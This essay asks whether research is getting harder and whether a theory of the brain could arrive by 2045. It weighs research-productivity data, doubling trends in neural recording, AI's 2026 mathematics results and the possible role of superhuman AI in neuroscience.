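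A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in doublings. A doubling now adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as it did in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was about 165,000 times as productive in 2014 if productivity is measured in transistors added per chip. Bloom and colleagues accept that their title could more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which predicts exponential growth, but it is less clearly right for brain science, because nobody knows how to count what researchers have understood.

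Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity fell so quickly in chip research because effort rose so quickly. If each idea makes the next one harder to find, a field that advances fast will reach the hard ideas sooner, so falling productivity may be a symptom of rapid progress. Chip research seems to have had something like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake for more than forty years, yet chips kept improving on schedule. But chip companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to do this, and no field can keep that up forever if all its researchers are human.

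### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They assumed that a disruptive paper replaces the work it built on, so later authors cite it without citing its sources. Each later paper counts +1 if it cites the paper but none of its sources, −1 if it cites both the paper and any of its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The paper's score is the average of these values. If six later papers cite it without its sources, two cite it with its sources and two cite only the sources, it scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

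Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62, based on citations in its first five years. In the physical sciences, the average score fell from 0.36 for papers published in 1945 to about zero for those published in 2010.

Other researchers soon questioned the measure. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded sources gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Databases are missing the sources of many old papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues left these papers out, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they allow for the problem. Alexander Petersen and colleagues noted that reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of an earlier paper's sources. This lowers scores even if new papers are as original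 as ever.

Average disruptiveness may not matter for the brain, though, because a theory of the brain might need only a few papers like Watson and Crick's. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant while the number of ordinary ones grew greatly.

### Recording more neurons

Neuroscience has its own version of Moore's law, for the number of neurons that experimenters can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, tracked this number from the 1950s onward. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) reports that they used 56 studies and found a doubling every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, which has largely come true, and laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands. Urai,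 Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, remark that a young researcher can now record more neurons in a day than her supervisor did in several years at the same stage.

The growth has probably sped up. In xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault fitted new curves to an updated set of electrode recordings. A conventional straight-line fit weights every study equally, but his method gave more weight to the largest recordings, most of which are recent, and produced a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that let the doubling time shrink fitted better and put the current figure at 3.6 years. For imaging, which records neurons with light, he estimated a little under two years but warned that new data could change this a lot. Stevenson then repeated the electrode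 analysis with somewhat different assumptions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

Zanichelli and colleagues report a hundredfold improvement in bandwidth since 2008. They calculate bandwidth by multiplying the number of neurons by how many times a second the instrument samples each one, counting at most 200 samples a second. A hundredfold rise over 17 years is about 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.6 years.

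### From a million neurons to 86 billion

The largest recordings so far cover about 1 million neurons, in mice. A human brain has 86,000 times as many, and 86,000 is about 2^16.4, so recording them all would take 16.4 more doublings. The answer in years depends on which doubling time continues:

| Source of the doubling time | Years per doubling | Years to reach 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
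| Stevenson and Kording, electrodes | 7.4 | 121 |
| Stevenson's 2021 analysis, electrodes | 4.5 to 5.6 | 74 to 92 |
| xcorr, electrodes, current rate | 3.6 | 59 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, bandwidth | 2.6 | 42 |
| xcorr, imaging | About 2 | 33 |
| Kurzweil's assumption for scanning tools | 1 | 16 |

Only Kurzweil's yearly doubling would finish before 2045, and none of the measured trends is that fast.

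The 42-year figure mixes two units by applying a growth rate for bandwidth to a number of neurons. The million-neuron recording took about two pictures a second. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would need 8.6 million times as much bandwidth, or 23 doublings, which would take about 59 years at the same rate. The starting point is also too high for humans, since nobody has recorded a million neurons in a person. Starting from the roughly 100 neurons that one probe can record in a human brain, reaching every neuron would take almost 30 doublings. That is about 220 years if the number doubles every 7.4 years and 76 years if it doubles every 2.6.

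None of these figures is a forecast, because the trends leave out the physical limits of recording from a living brain. The Neuropixels probe, a widely used electrode, has a shank 70 micrometers wide, 20 thick and about 10 millimeters long. If each probe recorded 1,000 neurons, a whole human brain would need 86 million of them, and their shanks would fill about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, roughly the volume of the brain. Thinner probes would help, but every electrode displaces some tissue, and electronics inside the skull give off heat. Optical imaging can avoid displacing tissue, but light scatters, and the fluorescent molecules fade with use. Stevenson and Kording knew that extending their trend to a whole human brain sounded absurd, but they pointed out that similar predictions about computers once had too.

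Even for the much smaller mouse brain, Urai and colleagues thought that researchers might record every neuron within two decades, or not for more than a century.

A new kind of instrument could get around these limits. *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) describes how molecular biologists might engineer cells to do part of the recording. A "ticker tape" molecule inside each neuron would record the cell's activity, for example as changes in a strand of DNA. Researchers would read the strands after the animal's death, taking as long as they needed, as they do when they map wiring. Kording expected such methods to move the bottleneck from getting data to interpreting it.

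### How much more data would explain

Stevenson and Kording also used recordings from the motor and visual cortex to test whether recording more neurons helps predict when a neuron will fire. It did not help models that treated each neuron separately, but models that included the neurons' effects on one another improved in proportion to the logarithm of the number recorded. Going from 100 neurons to 200 therefore helped about as much as going from 200 to 400.

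If that relationship holds, exponential growth in recordings produces only steady growth in accuracy, because accuracy rises by the same small amount each time the number doubles. This is close to Linden's objection that data may grow exponentially while insight grows linearly. But the relationship is not a general law. The recordings covered a tiny fraction of each neuron's inputs, and Stevenson and Kording expected accuracy to level off once researchers could record most of them. Even accurate prediction would not amount to an explanation.

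Larger recordings have sometimes made the brain look more complicated. In 2019 Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues recorded about 30,000 neurons in mice that were making decisions about striped patterns on a screen. Only about 18 percent of the neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the patterns. Other groups found that much of the activity across the cortex followed the animal's movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task. Urai and colleagues note that results like these are hard to connect to existing theories.

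But large recordings have also confirmed theories. Neurons called grid cells help rats keep track of where they are. Theorists had predicted that the combined activity of a group of these cells would always stay on a surface shaped like a doughnut. Researchers could check this only by recording many of the cells at once, and in 2021 a team reported that the prediction was right. In flies, better instruments confirmed a theory of how a ring of neurons tracks which way the animal is facing. Both theories existed before the evidence that confirmed them, so the pace of brain science also depends on how quickly people, or machines, come up with good theories.

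### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI speeding up the search for new ideas. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims that the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress worth publishing on roughly one in eleven. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech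 and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

One paper answers a question about polynomial equations for fractions, which Matiyasevich had settled for whole numbers in 1970. The question for fractions had stayed open because mathematicians could not find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. OpenAI's model found a proof that does not require picking them out. Another paper proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the whole conjecture with Claude.

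Extending the earlier record of four problems a year would have predicted at most two in six months. Bloom's figures describe fields in which people did the research, and the mathematics of 2026 shows how quickly such a trend can stop holding when machines take over much of the work. The same could happen to the trends in brain recording, but the mathematics example doesn't show that it will.

A proof can also be found long before anyone understands it. After OpenAI solved an earlier problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports their worry that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have also signed the letter. In *The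 Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas once they understood them. He added that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came before people understood it, shows how that might happen. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that the proof was about 250,000 pages long when Alpöge announced it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how people soon reduced the computer-checked version to 76,000 lines of code, and how some leading mathematicians were starting to understand it.

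### What carries over to the brain

Defector argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields that depend on deduction, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that it will have less effect in fields that depend on experiment. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. But testing an idea about memory usually requires breeding mice, operating on them, training them for weeks and recording from their neurons.

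Suppose a project takes three years, two for work with animals and one for planning, analysis and writing. An AI that did all the planning, analysis and writing instantly would shorten the project to two years. Research would then go only 50 percent faster, a much smaller speedup than in mathematics.

But this calculation assumes that the AI would run the same experiments. If it chose them well enough to need only a quarter as many, the project would take six months. It could also look for explanations in published data, or try experiments on a model of the animal first, as Tolias's group did when it used a network to design pictures for mice. Nobody has measured how much time this could save across neuroscience.

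AI has already removed one bottleneck in brain research. Under the Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain, people would have spent years correcting software's mistakes, at a cost of at least 96 percent of the combined budget for imaging and correction. Asimov Press counts Google's tracing system PATHFINDER, which can now check much of the tracing itself, among the advances that have reduced the need for human correction. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut important types of error at least tenfold, so that correction now costs about as much as imaging.

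As tracing gets faster, the remaining difficulties matter more. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers would fill about a billion gigabytes, and a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. New AI compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold. But faster tracing does not speed up the microscopes, and a finished map still does not explain what the circuits do.

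AI was well suited to tracing neurons because people had already corrected the paths of many neurons by hand, so engineers could train software on those examples and measure its errors. AlphaFold also had correct answers to learn from, but researchers don't yet have correct explanations of brain regions that they could use to train AI.

A machine might still find explanations if it had some other way to test them. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had a language model write short programs to predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose between options with changing rewards. The system kept the programs that predicted the choices best and asked the model to improve them. The final programs generally predicted choices better than the best models scientists had designed, and people could read them and see the strategy they described. This is a step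 from prediction toward explanation, but the programs explain behavior in a simple task and don't identify the neurons that carry out the strategy. An AI-made account of how a region of the cortex supports language or planning would be much stronger evidence that the acceleration in mathematics had reached brain science.

### Superhuman AI before a theory of the brain

People could build a machine that surpasses the human mind before they understand the mind, though Allen and Greaves assumed they would have to understand it first. AI companies are improving their systems without a theory of the brain, and a machine that was better than people at research could then work on neuroscience.

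According to Bloom's equation, if research productivity in neuroscience fell as fast as it did in chip making, the number of researchers would have to double every ten years just to keep progress steady. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, but a company can add AI researchers as fast as it can get chips and electricity. AI researchers could also read every paper in a field too large for any person to keep up with, which should help them notice when two distant findings have the same explanation.

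More intelligence would not make mice grow faster or stop brain tissue from scattering light, so a superhuman AI would also have to wait for its experiments unless it could invent better instruments or learn much more from existing data. It might do both. Levinthal's proteins and Koch's neurons show that counting possibilities and assuming a blind search can be misleading, and a better theorist would need to search less. But if the data lack crucial facts, for example because nobody can measure most neuropeptides in a living brain, even an excellent theorist will have to wait for somebody to collect them.

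When a theory of the brain arrives therefore depends heavily on when superhuman AI does. If such AI arrives in the 2030s, a theory by 2045 would be much more plausible than the trends in neural recording suggest. If it doesn't, researchers will probably still be working on the theory long after 2045, even with much better maps and recordings.

An AI might also find a theory of the brain that people struggle to follow. Chomsky thought that a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple, and a superhuman AI could be the first chance to test this. People might then have a correct answer that they did not yet understand, as mathematicians did after Alpöge's announcement, but they could ask the AI for a shorter version.
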